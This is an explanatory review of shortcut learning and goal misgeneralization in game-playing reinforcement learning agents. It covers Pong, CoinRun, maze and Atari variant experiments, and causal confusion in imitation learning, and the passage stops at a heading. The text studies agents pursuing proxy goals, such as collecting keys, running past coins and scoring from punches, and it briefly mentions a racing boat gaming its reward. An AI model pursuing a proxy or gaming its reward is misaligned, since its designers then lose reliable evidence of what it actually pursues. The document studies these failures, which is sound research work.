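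The new order should move every colour, as blue, green, red does. A policy that repeats the old order then presses no correct buttons, whereas random guessing would get one right on average. Swapping only blue and green would leave red in its usual place and give the policy one correct press, the same as the guessing average. The experimenter should also record which buttons the agent presses, since a merely confused agent is unlikely to produce exactly the old sequence. If the rules fix the order, as with a key and a door, the experimenter can start the agent partway through the sequence.

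Lu and colleagues used a control that keeps the order of events and changes the intervals between them, but they applied it in training as well as testing. Their agent runs laps of an imaginary track and has to send one pulse to a counter after each lap. It observes only whether it is running, passing the finish line or paused. Each episode has 2 to 6 laps, each lap takes 10 to 60 running steps, and up to two pauses of at most 25 steps interrupt it. The pauses fall in the middle of laps, so that the agent can't tell from elapsed time how far round the track it is.

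The agent counted correctly in every test episode with four laps. That alone would prove little, because the count includes only the first pulse after each finish line. A policy that pulses at every step also gets a perfect count, with about 650 false alarms per episode. Lu and colleagues therefore also scored the timing of the pulses, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the agent scored 0.999. By their formula, a single pulse one step late in a four-lap episode would reduce the score to about 0.92.

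Because the intervals were randomised, the agent could not have succeeded by learning a fixed schedule. But the task doesn't test reliance on order, because every finish line requires the same action and an agent could succeed by pulsing whenever one appears. Testing order would require a second kind of landmark that needs a different action, with the two kinds appearing in a new sequence.

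## Following an accompanying object, colour or place instead of the goal

The agent in the invented level follows a proxy cue, the lamp that stood beside the correct exit throughout training. Agents trained on Pong also mistakenly rely on proxy cues.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and tries to hit a ball past the other player. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height almost always matches the ball's. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports a correlation above 0.99 between the two heights. An agent can therefore place its own paddle by looking at the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers on the screen.

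The researchers noticed this because they had built an agent whose decisions people can read. It receives a list of objects, calculates relations such as the distance between two of them, and chooses its move with a decision tree. When they followed the tree's branches in one game position, they saw that the move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

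They then tested this agent and ordinary image-based agents on a variant in which the opponent is invisible but still plays. Both kinds fell to about the level of random play. A second variant, Lazy Enemy, keeps the opponent visible but stops it from moving while the ball travels towards the agent. Blüml and colleagues explain that the software reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, during this time, keeps overwriting the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. The ball moves as usual, and the opponent has less time to get into position for the next shot, which if anything helps the agent.

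The table lists the scores of six agents trained only on standard Pong. C51, i-DQN and MDQN are later relatives of DQN, and IMPALA is a method designed for training on many machines at once. The last column shows the performance change, calculated from the rounded scores and the random score of −20.62.

| Agent | Standard Pong | Opponent frozen | Performance change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
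| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |

A score of −15 means losing by about 21 points to 6. IMPALA is the exception, and its small fall could be chance, since the confidence intervals for its two scores overlap. C51 played standard Pong even worse than IMPALA and still lost most of its advantage over random play, so IMPALA's weaker play on the standard game doesn't explain why its score fell so little. Blüml and colleagues suggest that features of IMPALA's training may make it more robust in general, but they did not test this.

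Agents can learn to beat the frozen opponent. PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained on this variant averaged 18.1 on it, while agents trained on standard Pong averaged 16.0 on standard Pong and −12.6 on the variant. The ball alone also provides enough information to play. When the researchers removed the opponent from the object list before training, the decision-tree agents learned to play both standard Pong and the version with the invisible opponent.

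Freezing the opponent could also confuse an image-based agent that normally tracks the ball, because it produces pictures the agent has rarely seen, with the ball and the opponent's paddle at very different heights. Recording where the agent's paddle goes would help to distinguish this confusion from following the opponent. An agent that follows the opponent should leave its paddle near the opponent's frozen height, whereas there is no particular reason to expect this of a confused agent.

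### Why importance maps looked reassuring

Importance maps for the image-based agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is what one would expect from an agent that plays properly. A simple invented model shows how the maps could look right while the policy was wrong. Suppose that an agent moves its paddle towards the height

*y* = *we* + (1 − *w*)*b*,

where *e* is the opponent's height, *b* is the ball's, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. On standard Pong, *e* and *b* are nearly equal, so *y* is close to *b* whatever the weight. With the opponent frozen, the agent misses the ball's height by

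|*y* − *b*| = *w*|*e* − *b*|.

If the opponent is stuck 50 pixels from the ball's height, an agent with *w* = 0.8 is 40 pixels off and misses, while an agent with *w* = 0.1 is 5 pixels off and may still hit the ball. Both agents respond to both objects, so a map could highlight the ball and the opponent for either agent. The highlighting might differ in strength, but someone who only checks whether the agent attends to the ball would approve of both.

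An agent could use the ball's horizontal position to decide when to move and the opponent's paddle to decide where. A saliency map would then correctly mark the ball as important but wouldn't show that the agent ignores its height.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known early demonstration of game agents following a proxy cue uses CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

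An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it often, because the coin may lie in its path. In a 2023 paper on the same problem, also called *CoinRun*, the trained agent collected the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's rate is weak evidence that it was aiming for the coin. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it ran straight past coins that were not in its way. Langosco and colleagues estimated the rate of accidental collection by making the coin invisible. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this estimate predicted, so they may not have ignored it completely.

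The failure became much less common when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and larger shares helped further. If a policy of always running right collected a randomly placed coin 55% of the time, it would miss 45% of the coins in those levels, or about 0.9% of all coins in training. The original levels gave the agents no reason to learn to go to the coin. Even such a small loss was enough to change what most agents learned, which suggests that going to the coin was not especially hard to learn.

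Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied the range of coin positions instead. Their agent also ran past the coin when it had trained only with coins at the far end of the level. Spreading the training coins evenly over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

The original agents might have been heading for the wall at the end rather than just running right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

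PPO also trains a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of the coin did not discernibly change them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies. An experimenter who examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent was looking for the wall and wrongly predicted its behaviour once the wall was passable.

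### Places and colours in mazes

Langosco and colleagues found a similar reliance on place in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner, and when they moved it, the mouse still went to that corner. It can't have been repeating a memorised route, since every maze had a different layout.

Varying the cheese's position slightly during training helped less than varying the coin's position did in CoinRun. The researchers trained agents with the cheese placed at random within regions of different sizes around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that going to the corner first remains a good plan as long as the cheese is somewhere nearby, whereas the 2% of CoinRun levels with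 random coins included some where running to the end failed completely.

A policy that heads for a place and one that follows a memorised route can look alike until the experimenter moves the start or the goal. Langosco and colleagues used this difference to check their formal test for goal misgeneralization, which compares a purposeful agent with an aimless "device". They scripted both kinds of path in a 20 × 20 grid. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a purposeful agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met the memorised route. The test is hard to use on real games because the calculation quickly becomes impractical as the game grows.

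In another maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent could not find it by learning a location. At test time, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to it. Each object shared one feature with the original goal, and neither was obviously more familiar, so the result shows that the agent relied more on colour than on shape. Whether that is a shortcut depends on the designer's intention, because "fetch the yellow thing" and "fetch the line" describe the training task equally well.

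### Keys that stop being useful

Langosco and colleagues built a maze game in which opening a chest earns a reward and uses up one key. Collecting a key earns nothing by itself. Unlike the cues in the other examples, keys are useful in the game, but only while there are chests left to open. The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then played in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

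In the new mazes, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. The researchers describe its apparent goal as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests.

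*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a later paper that includes this game, uses two kinds of level that make the cause easier to see. One has 3 keys and 10 chests, and the other has 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent can open at most three chests in either. In the first kind, every key can open a chest, so an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them a little too early but still goes on to open chests. In the second kind, only three keys are useful, and the same agent makes long detours for the other seven. The paper calls the second kind "distinguishing" levels, because a policy that pursues the proxy behaves differently there from one that pursues the true goal. This classification is approximate, since it ignores where the objects are and whether the agent can reach them.

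The maximum number of chests an agent can open is the same in both kinds of level, so a drop in reward is not due to fewer rewards being available. However, the agent could also score lower because the new mazes are arranged differently, so its useless detours are better evidence than the drop in reward.

### When the scenery becomes a cue

Some proxies have no effect on the game. In a side-scrolling game, for example, the timer and the background hills change as the character advances, so a network could use them to track how far it has got and which move comes next. Researchers call it observational overfitting when an agent fits its policy to such parts of the picture because they carry information about the training levels.

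An experimenter can test for this kind of shortcut by changing how a game looks without changing how it works. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) provides a platform game built for this purpose. One setting can change the background, the lighting or the character's appearance without affecting how anything moves or what earns reward.

Their formal argument concerns policies without memory. Let *s* be the true state of the game, *o* the picture on the screen and ξ the visual settings. The game draws picture *o* with probability *O*_ξ(*o* | *s*), and the policy then chooses action *a* with probability π(*a* | *o*). Adding up over all possible pictures gives

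π_ξ(*a* | *s*) = Σ_*o* π(*a* | *o*) *O*_ξ(*o* | *s*),

the probability of each action in each true state. Changing the visual settings therefore has the same effect as replacing the agent with another one that sees the true state and follows π_ξ. Any difference in score comes from the agent choosing different actions, since the rules and rewards are the same.

This rules out harder game rules as an explanation for a lower score, but the new picture may lack information a player needs. Heavy noise or extreme brightness could hide the edge of a platform, and even a perfect policy would then have to guess.

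### What happened when only the picture changed

Cherepanov and colleagues built 34 pairs of training and test settings, with the two settings in each pair differing in a single visual feature. For each pair, they trained ten PPO agents that saw one image at a time, so the agents had no memory and could not see motion directly. An episode was a success if the character covered nearly the full distance of a perfect run before time ran out.

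| What changed | Pairs | Success on training picture | Success on changed picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, such as brightness, hue or noise | 9 | 83% | 11% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82% | 16% |
| Colour of the level layout | 1 | 86% | 32% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% |
| Added distractors | 6 | 81% | 56% |
| Appearance of the agent's character | 5 | 76% | 60% |

The order of the rows is not a general ranking of what disturbs agents, because Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a pilot study with the same kind of agent, looking for a mixture of large and small effects. The layout result also comes from a single pair. The figures overstate how well the agents performed, because the researchers tested each agent repeatedly during training and kept its best result on each picture, even if the two best results came at different times.

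As a baseline for the success rates, a policy that holds down right and jump at every step succeeds in 59% of episodes, although unnecessary jumps lose points and its total reward is far lower than a trained agent's. On filtered pictures, the trained agents succeeded much less often than this policy, which ignores the screen. The filtered pictures must therefore have led them to choose worse actions than they would have by ignoring the screen too.

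Many of the failures were near misses. With filters, agents covered about 12% less distance, while their success rate fell by 87% of its original value. Episodes end only when time runs out, so an agent that moves slightly more slowly can fall just short. Both measures are needed to judge the damage, because the success rate alone overstates it and distance alone makes it look trivial.

Results vary most when the background changes. The performance of agents trained on a black background fell from 90% to 7% when the background turned purple, and to 1% when it was random noise. For agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds, performance fell only from 80% to 65% on three new colours. Agents trained on three background images did as well on a new image as on the old ones.

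The background was black in every training image, so it carried no information about the right action, and it would be misleading to say that the first group used it as a cue. The network had probably learned to recognise platforms and the character in ways that work only against black. This is still a shortcut, but it differs from the observational overfitting that a timer makes possible, in which the agent uses the scenery to work out where it is.

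### Distractors that resemble the agent

A distractor is an object or visual change that is irrelevant to the task. All the agents in the next table trained without added objects, and the objects added in the tests could not affect the character. "Sticky" is the benchmark's name for one type of distractor.

| Agent's character | Objects added in the test | Success without them | Success with them |
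|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | Characters of 27 kinds | 80% | 80% |
| Skeleton | Skeletons | 70% | 69% |
| Skeleton | "Sticky" characters of 27 kinds | 90% | 77% |
| Skeleton | "Sticky" skeletons | 70% | 48% |
| Teal circle | Indigo circles | 99% | 57% |
| Teal circle | Seven teal circles | 75% | 6% |

Some of the agents had probably not learned the game at all. The agents that later met ordinary skeletons averaged 70%, with a standard error of 15 points, which is what seven perfect agents and three that never succeeded would produce. Their average hardly changed when the skeletons appeared, so the skeletons apparently did not disturb the agents that had learned to play.

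Adding seven copies of the agent's own teal circle reduced success by far the most, and in a further test success fell steadily as the number of copies rose to 11. The ordinary skeletons also looked like the agent but did no harm, so resemblance alone doesn't explain the drop. The test variants also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't show which property of the circles mattered.

The circles may also have hidden information the agents needed. A person surrounded by identical circles could press a button and see which one responds. These agents see a single still image and remember nothing, so they may have been unable to tell which circle was theirs. Repeating the test with agents that see several successive frames would show how much of the failure comes from this limit.

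### Needing a cue and being thrown off by a new object

The Pong agents relied on an object that was present throughout training, while the platform agents scored lower when objects they had never seen were added. An agent can't have learned to depend on something it never saw, so a drop in score after a new object appears is not evidence that the agent needs an irrelevant cue. To tell the two problems apart, the experimenter has to remove or move the old cue in one variant and add a new object in another.

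One variant of the invented level could remove the lamp, a second could move it beside the wrong exit, and a third could leave it beside the correct exit and add a vase beside the wrong one. The table compares four policies that handle the rest of the level correctly.

| Policy | Lamp removed | Lamp beside the wrong exit | Vase added beside the wrong exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the lamp | **has to guess** | **fails** | succeeds |
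| Follows the lamp, or the star if there is no lamp | succeeds | **fails** | succeeds |
| Follows the star but is drawn to new objects | succeeds | succeeds | **fails** |
| Follows the star and ignores everything else | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

An agent might fail all three variants because any change to the picture disrupts its behaviour, but it would then also fail the control with the lamp on the far side of the correct door.

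The two Pong variants correspond to the first two columns. Hiding the opponent removes the cue, and freezing it makes the cue misleading. The image-based agents dropped to about random play when the opponent was hidden, so they seem to have needed the cue, not just relied on it more than on the ball.

Replacing a background is harder to interpret because it removes the old scene and adds a new one at once. If the agent trained on several scenes, the experimenter can avoid this problem by swapping one familiar scene for another. Suppose that in training, every forest level had a pit in the middle and no desert level did. A forest level without a pit then contains only things the agent has seen before. If the agent still jumps where the pit would have been, it has been using the forest as its cue.

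## The Atari simplification experiments and what they prove

The Pong variant with the frozen opponent comes from a 2025 study in which Blüml and colleagues tested agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games, many of them easier than the originals. Earlier tests of generalization had usually given agents new or more complex levels, where a low score is hard to interpret because people may struggle too. Easier games avoid that problem. Someone who can guide a chicken across a busy road can also guide it across an empty one, so an agent that manages only the busy road has presumably learned something other than how to cross roads. This inference is much safer for some variants than for others.

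### The agents and the variants

The main comparison covers six algorithms that learn from the screen image: DQN and its relatives C51, MDQN and i-DQN, plus PPO and IMPALA. The agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. They then played the variants without further training. The paper gives the number of variants as 30 in one place and 32 in another.

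In *Freeway*, a chicken earns a point each time it crosses the road, and getting hit by a car knocks it back. One variant stops the cars. In *Frostbite*, the player builds an igloo by jumping between rows of drifting ice, then enters it to complete the level. One variant holds the ice still, so the player no longer has to time each jump. In *Kangaroo*, a mother climbs ladders to rescue her child. One variant removes the monkeys and coconuts that get in her way.

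Other variants are not obviously easier. Changing a colour does not affect the difficulty, and a new maze in *Ms. Pac-Man* is just a different maze. The paper's main chart separates variants designed to simplify a game from those on which Blüml and colleagues expected little or no improvement, although they call them all simplifications in the text.

### People and agents on 15 games

For the human study, Blüml and colleagues chose one variant of each of 15 games. They picked variants on which most agents had performed worse and on which they expected people to perform as well as before or better. This is a reasonable way to look for differences between people and agents, but the 15 results can't show how often agents fail on simplifications in general.

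The paper reports 134 participants in one place and 128 in another, which is about nine people per game either way. None were experts. They practised on the original game, played it again for a score, and then played the variant.

People's scores rose sharply on 11 games and noticeably on two more. They fell slightly on *Bank Heist* and clearly on *Ms. Pac-Man*. Some bars extend far beyond the chart's scale, with the largest reaching 7,064%. Performance change can be this large when the original score is barely above random play, so the direction of a change is more informative than its size.

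The *Bank Heist* variant is an odd choice for a simplification. Police cars chase the player constantly and each successful robbery earns more, so the result depends on how well the player can escape. For *Ms. Pac-Man*, Blüml and colleagues suggest that people were tired, since most had begun to score slightly lower before they saw the variant. They also suggest that people may have learned a safe path through the old maze that didn't work in the new one. If so, some people had learned a shortcut too. Every agent's performance still dropped more than the people's did.

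The comparison favours people in two ways. They could keep learning while they played the variant, whereas the agents' networks stayed fixed, and they had more room to improve. On standard Pong, for example, the participants lost heavily and DQN came close to a perfect score, so DQN could hardly have gained from an easier opponent. This helps explain why the agents didn't improve, but not why they got so much worse.

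Even IMPALA, the most robust of the six agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, yet on average it stayed above the level of a human expert. This is possible because some agents start far above the expert. For example, an agent whose human-normalized score drops 60% from 3 still scores 1.2.

The table shows how far each agent's average human-normalized score fell, according to the researchers' conference poster. A fall of 1 equals the difference between a random player's score and a human expert's. The last four agents are object-centric and were trained with PPO.

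| Agent | What it receives | Fall in human-normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| MDQN | Screen image | 1.4 |
| C51 | Screen image | 1.4 |
| DQN | Screen image | 1.3 |
| PPO | Screen image | 1.2 |
| i-DQN | Screen image | 1.0 |
| IMPALA | Screen image | 0.5 |
| Binary Mask | Image showing only where objects are | 0.7 |
| Planes | Separate image layer for each type of object | 0.6 |
| OC-NN | List of objects, read by a neural network | 0.6 |
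| SCoBots | List of objects, read by a decision tree | 0.2 |

C51's average is not quite comparable with the others, because trained C51 agents were not available for every game.

The results also suggest that an off-policy method in its usual form offers little protection against shortcuts on full-size games. DQN and its relatives are off-policy, yet three of the four fell further than PPO. Blüml and colleagues think IMPALA's robustness probably comes from its correction for off-policy data, its many parallel players and its smoother updates. These results don't contradict the maze experiments, in which DQN kept its skills only while its stored experience remained varied.

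### Object lists help with colours, less with rules

Blüml and colleagues included the object-centric agents because people seem to see a game as a set of objects, and an agent that does the same might generalize better. As they expected, colour changes hardly affected these agents. This is partly due to the design. Earlier tools for Atari read the objects' positions from the console's memory, and recolouring a car doesn't change its position.

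All the object-centric agents, however, lost a great deal of performance on most variants that changed the gameplay, although they generally did better than the PPO agent that used the screen image. The decision-tree agents lost the least, under 30% on nine of the 15 games.

The decision-tree agents lost about 20% overall, according to the paper. The poster shows a fall of 0.2 in their human-normalized score, which is probably the same result. A fall of 0.2 is a 20% loss only if the agents started at exactly the expert's level, a score of 1. An agent that started at 0.5 would have lost 40%. An agent with a low score also has less to lose, so a small fall on this scale doesn't necessarily show robustness. The count of nine games is better evidence, because it measures each loss relative to the agent's own starting point.

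### The JAXtari experiment

Delfosse and colleagues later ran a similar test on 15 of the games they had rebuilt for JAXtari. Seven of these, including *Pong*, *Freeway* and *Frostbite*, had also appeared in the human study. The other eight included *Tennis*, *Skiing* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. PPO agents trained on the unmodified games for 10 million steps (40 million frames), a fifth of the training in the 2025 study. An agent from each of three training seeds then played ten episodes of every variant.

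The agents did worse on most variants than on the original games and seldom did better. Simplifying a game, or just replacing the pictures of its objects, made image-based agents fail on several games. Delfosse and colleagues chart the change for each game and variant but don't list the values, and they discuss the results mainly in aggregate.

This experiment's main contribution is to repeat the pattern in games built differently. The 2025 variants overwrote the console's memory while a game ran, which might have caused glitches that disrupted the agents' play. JAXtari changes the program itself, and the agents still failed. They also learned the same shortcuts in the rebuilt games as in the originals, for instance in *Kangaroo* and *Bank Heist*. Several of the same researchers ran both studies, so this is not an independent replication.

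The overall average is harder to interpret because the variants differ so much. One doubles the speed of the enemies in *Beam Rider*, which would probably lower any player's score. Another makes the player invincible in *Phoenix*. A third stops awarding points for pellets in *Ms. Pac-Man*, which removes the ordinary source of reward. The documentation also lists 25 variants for *Kangaroo* and four for *Asteroids*, so *Kangaroo* could dominate an average that doesn't correct for the difference. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, standard algorithms find reward so rarely that calculating the relative change in performance may mean dividing by almost zero.

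Delfosse and colleagues also average the size of the changes regardless of direction, and take the result, which is well above zero, as a sign of consistent collapse. That doesn't follow, because changes of −40% on one variant and +40% on another would average 40% in size but zero when the signs are kept. The evidence for a general decline is that the signed change was negative for most variants.

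### When the game is merely unfamiliar

A neural network produces an action for any image, including images unlike any it was trained on. Training never corrected its responses to those images, so the responses may be useless even if the network relied on all the right information in the original game. When the cars in *Freeway* stop, an image-based agent receives several successive frames in which no traffic moves, and its failure could simply be a response to this unfamiliar input.

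The platform-game agents that failed on a purple background after training on a black one make this a serious possibility.

The object-centric agents take a list of objects as input, which doesn't change when a colour does. Their scores hardly changed with colour, but they still failed when the gameplay changed, so strange colours or textures can't be the reason for those failures. However, an object list can also be unfamiliar. If it includes each car's last four positions, those positions almost always differed in training but are all the same in the variant. The results therefore show that an unfamiliar picture isn't the only cause of failure, but they don't rule out an unfamiliar situation as a cause.

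Both studies compare each variant only with the original game, though a control variant would help. For *Freeway*, for example, JAXtari has one variant that halves the cars' speed and another that stops them. If an agent did well at half speed and failed only with stopped cars, it could handle some change in speed, and the complete lack of movement would be the more likely problem. If it already failed at half speed, it probably relied on the usual timing of the traffic.

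The definition of a shortcut is also hard to apply to the test with stopped cars. A shortcut fails when a feature *irrelevant* to the task changes, but the cars' speed is relevant because it affects when it is safe to cross. An agent that fails with stopped cars has learned a narrower rule than "go when the way is clear". Calling that rule a shortcut assumes that the designers intended the broader one. Most people would agree that they did, but the assumption is easier to defend for a car's colour than for its speed.

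### Easier for whom?

People bring knowledge to a game that a new agent lacks. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They designed a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then redrew the game in several ways without changing its structure, reward or shortest solution. For each version, they recruited a different group of 120 people online, told them the controls and asked them to finish quickly, but did not explain the goal.

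| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
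| All these kinds of information hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

The last figures may understate the difficulty, because many people gave up before finishing, and the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many participants said they could finish only by memorising the game.

The full game was too hard for the reinforcement learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues trained one on smaller versions. Replacing objects with plain blocks, adding decoys and disguising the empty space made no significant difference to how fast the agent learned. It needed nearly twice as many actions when platforms no longer looked like other platforms and ladders no longer looked like other ladders. The researchers attribute this to the convolutional network, which processes similar patches of an image similarly wherever they appear. Each average covers five successful runs, so the experiment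 could have missed small effects.

Adding decoys made the game take people about four times as long, but it didn't make the smaller version any harder for a learning agent. Human performance is therefore an unreliable measure of how hard a change is for an agent. People know from everyday life that stationary cars are safe to walk past, but an agent that has only seen moving cars has had no opportunity to learn this. If it fails, that might show only that it lacks general knowledge, not that it followed a misleading cue in training.

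This objection has limits. Dubey and colleagues measured how quickly a player learns a game from scratch, and they trained a new agent on each version. Blüml and colleagues measured what an already trained agent does when its game changes. The earlier experiment gives a reason to question calling a version "easier", but it doesn't explain why trained agents fail.

Training new agents on a variant measures its difficulty without relying on people. By this measure, *Pong* with the frozen opponent is no harder than standard *Pong*, while *Kangaroo* without monkeys and coconuts is much harder than it looks. A very simple script can also test difficulty. The chicken in *Freeway* only needs to go up, so if no car is standing in its path, a script that holds the joystick up will score well. If a trained agent does worse than such a script, the difficulty of the task doesn't explain its low score.

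Prior knowledge can mislead people as well. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space. The 30 people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent acting at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players applied a rule that works in most games to a game where it failed, much as a trained agent does on an altered level.

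### When the variant changes the best strategy

Blüml and colleagues observed that agents in *Kangaroo* put fighting enemies ahead of rescuing the child. The game awards points for punching monkeys, so the agents are scoring, not misreading the screen. Removing the monkeys also removes those points. If punches provide a share *p* of an agent's score above random play, and the agent earns nothing extra elsewhere when the monkeys are gone, its performance changes by −*p*. An agent that got 90% of its points above random play from punching would therefore drop by 90%, even if it had never relied on a misleading cue. The *Kangaroo* agents are more like the racing boat that circled for targets than like the agents that ran past the coin.

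The usual training set-up can widen the gap between the agent's objective and a person's. In JAXtari, as in much other work on Atari, the training algorithm counts every positive reward as +1, so a 10-point ice block in *Frostbite* counts as much as a 200-point fish. Researchers then compare agents by their full point totals, even though the agents trained to collect many rewards regardless of size.

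Full points can also make a small mistake look like a collapse. On the first level of *Frostbite*, the igloo's 15 blocks earn 150 points, and entering it earns another 15 × 160 = 2,400. An agent that hopped across the static ice as well as before but missed the door would lose most of its score on that level, and it would be impossible to tell from the score alone which step had gone wrong.

A change that looks purely helpful can make an agent's sensible rule fail. In *Seaquest*, a submarine collects divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. One JAXtari variant keeps the oxygen full. An agent that had learned to surface when the gauge was low would lose its cue to surface and might never bring the divers up. Whether that rule counts as a shortcut depends on whether the designer considers surfacing for air part of the task.

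### Which results survive

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Agents collapse in Pong when the opponent freezes | Most of them relied on the opponent's paddle |
| Image-based agents fail after a change of pictures alone | Their policies depended on appearance, though not necessarily as a cue |
| Object-centric agents fail after changes to gameplay | They learned narrow rules, and unfamiliar colours are not the reason |
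| Agents fail in *Kangaroo* without monkeys | Little, because many of their points disappeared |
| Agents fail in *Bank Heist* and *Ms. Pac-Man* | Little about shortcuts, because people scored lower too |

The Pong result is the most secure because it doesn't depend only on the fall in score. The decision tree, the test with the invisible opponent and the retrained agents all support the same explanation. Few of the other games have this combination of evidence, so the experiments don't fully support the claim that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. None of the three objections undermines the more modest claim that a high score on a standard Atari game doesn't guarantee competence on an easier version.

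The 2025 results also show that noise in the agent's actions is not enough to prevent shortcut learning. Those agents trained and played with sticky actions but still failed on the variants. Even with sticky actions, the opponent in *Pong* follows the ball and the cars in *Freeway* move, so an agent can still rely on either. The JAXtari results are not evidence either way, because Delfosse and colleagues switched sticky actions off.

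JAXtari already contains most of what a better-controlled test of Pong would need. One variant moves the opponent's paddle sideways, which makes the picture unfamiliar but keeps the paddle level with the ball. Another makes the opponent move at random, so its height no longer follows the ball's. An agent that relies on the opponent's height should cope with the first variant and fail the second, while an agent that struggles with any unfamiliar picture should have trouble with both.

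## Agents trained on demonstrations: copied actions and memorised scenes

The agents in the Atari experiments learned from their own play, so training could correct a rule that lost them points. An agent trained by behavioural cloning learns only to predict a demonstrator's next action, and doesn't play until training is over. The previous action is often the best single predictor of the next one, because people hold down a key or pedal for many frames. The agent can therefore predict well by copying the last action, without using the information the demonstrator was responding to.

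### A car that stays stopped because it was stopped

Suppose a recording begins with a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes for 20 seconds, then accelerates for 10 seconds once the light turns green. At ten frames a second, the recording has 200 frames of braking and 100 of accelerating. One policy repeats the previous action, while another chooses its action from the colour of the light but misclassifies that colour in 3% of frames.

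| Policy | Correct on the recording | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the previous action | 299 of 300 frames (99.7%) | Never moves |
| Reads the light, with errors | 291 of 300 frames (97%) | Drives off, with some jerks |

On the recording, the copying policy is wrong only in the frame where the driver switches pedals. It is right again in the next frame because the recording supplies the driver's new action as the previous one. When the policy drives the car itself, the previous action is its own, so if it was braking, it keeps braking. Even replaying a fixed list of actions would eventually get the car moving.

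Testing on new recordings would not expose a policy that copies the previous action, because copying predicts those recordings equally well. A higher frame rate makes copying look even better. If the player changes action once in 30 seconds, the copying policy is wrong in one frame in 30 at one frame a second, but in only one in 600 at 20 frames a second.

### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard account of this failure. In causal confusion, the trained policy depends on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action in the recordings instead of on the cause of that action.

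They illustrate this with two hypothetical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded actions well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on. When that network drives, only its own braking can turn the light on, so it doesn't start braking. The second network can see only the road, so it learns to brake for pedestrians.

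De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by printing the previous action as a small number on the screen of three Atari games, *Pong*, *Enduro* and *UpNDown*. They trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations, one with the number on the screen and one without. They ran similar tests on two simple control tasks. The agents given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or failed completely. In *Pong*, the network given the number predicted unseen expert actions better than the other but scored lower when it played. Ordinary overfitting can't explain that result, because an overfitted network would also predict unseen actions badly.

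Adding the previous action made no significant difference to the training of GAIL, an imitation method that plays during training and adjusts its behaviour to resemble the demonstrations. This fits the explanation, because a policy that copies its previous action soon behaves unlike the expert when it plays during training.

De Haan and colleagues report results for more realistic driving from Dequan Wang and others, who trained two versions of an imitator in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Only one version received the car's recent path.

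| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Adding history improved the network's predictions but made its driving worse. Collision counts varied widely (6.49 ± 5.72 with history), and nobody tested what information the network used from the car's path. Copying past actions is a likely explanation, but these figures alone don't establish it.

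### Copycat agents

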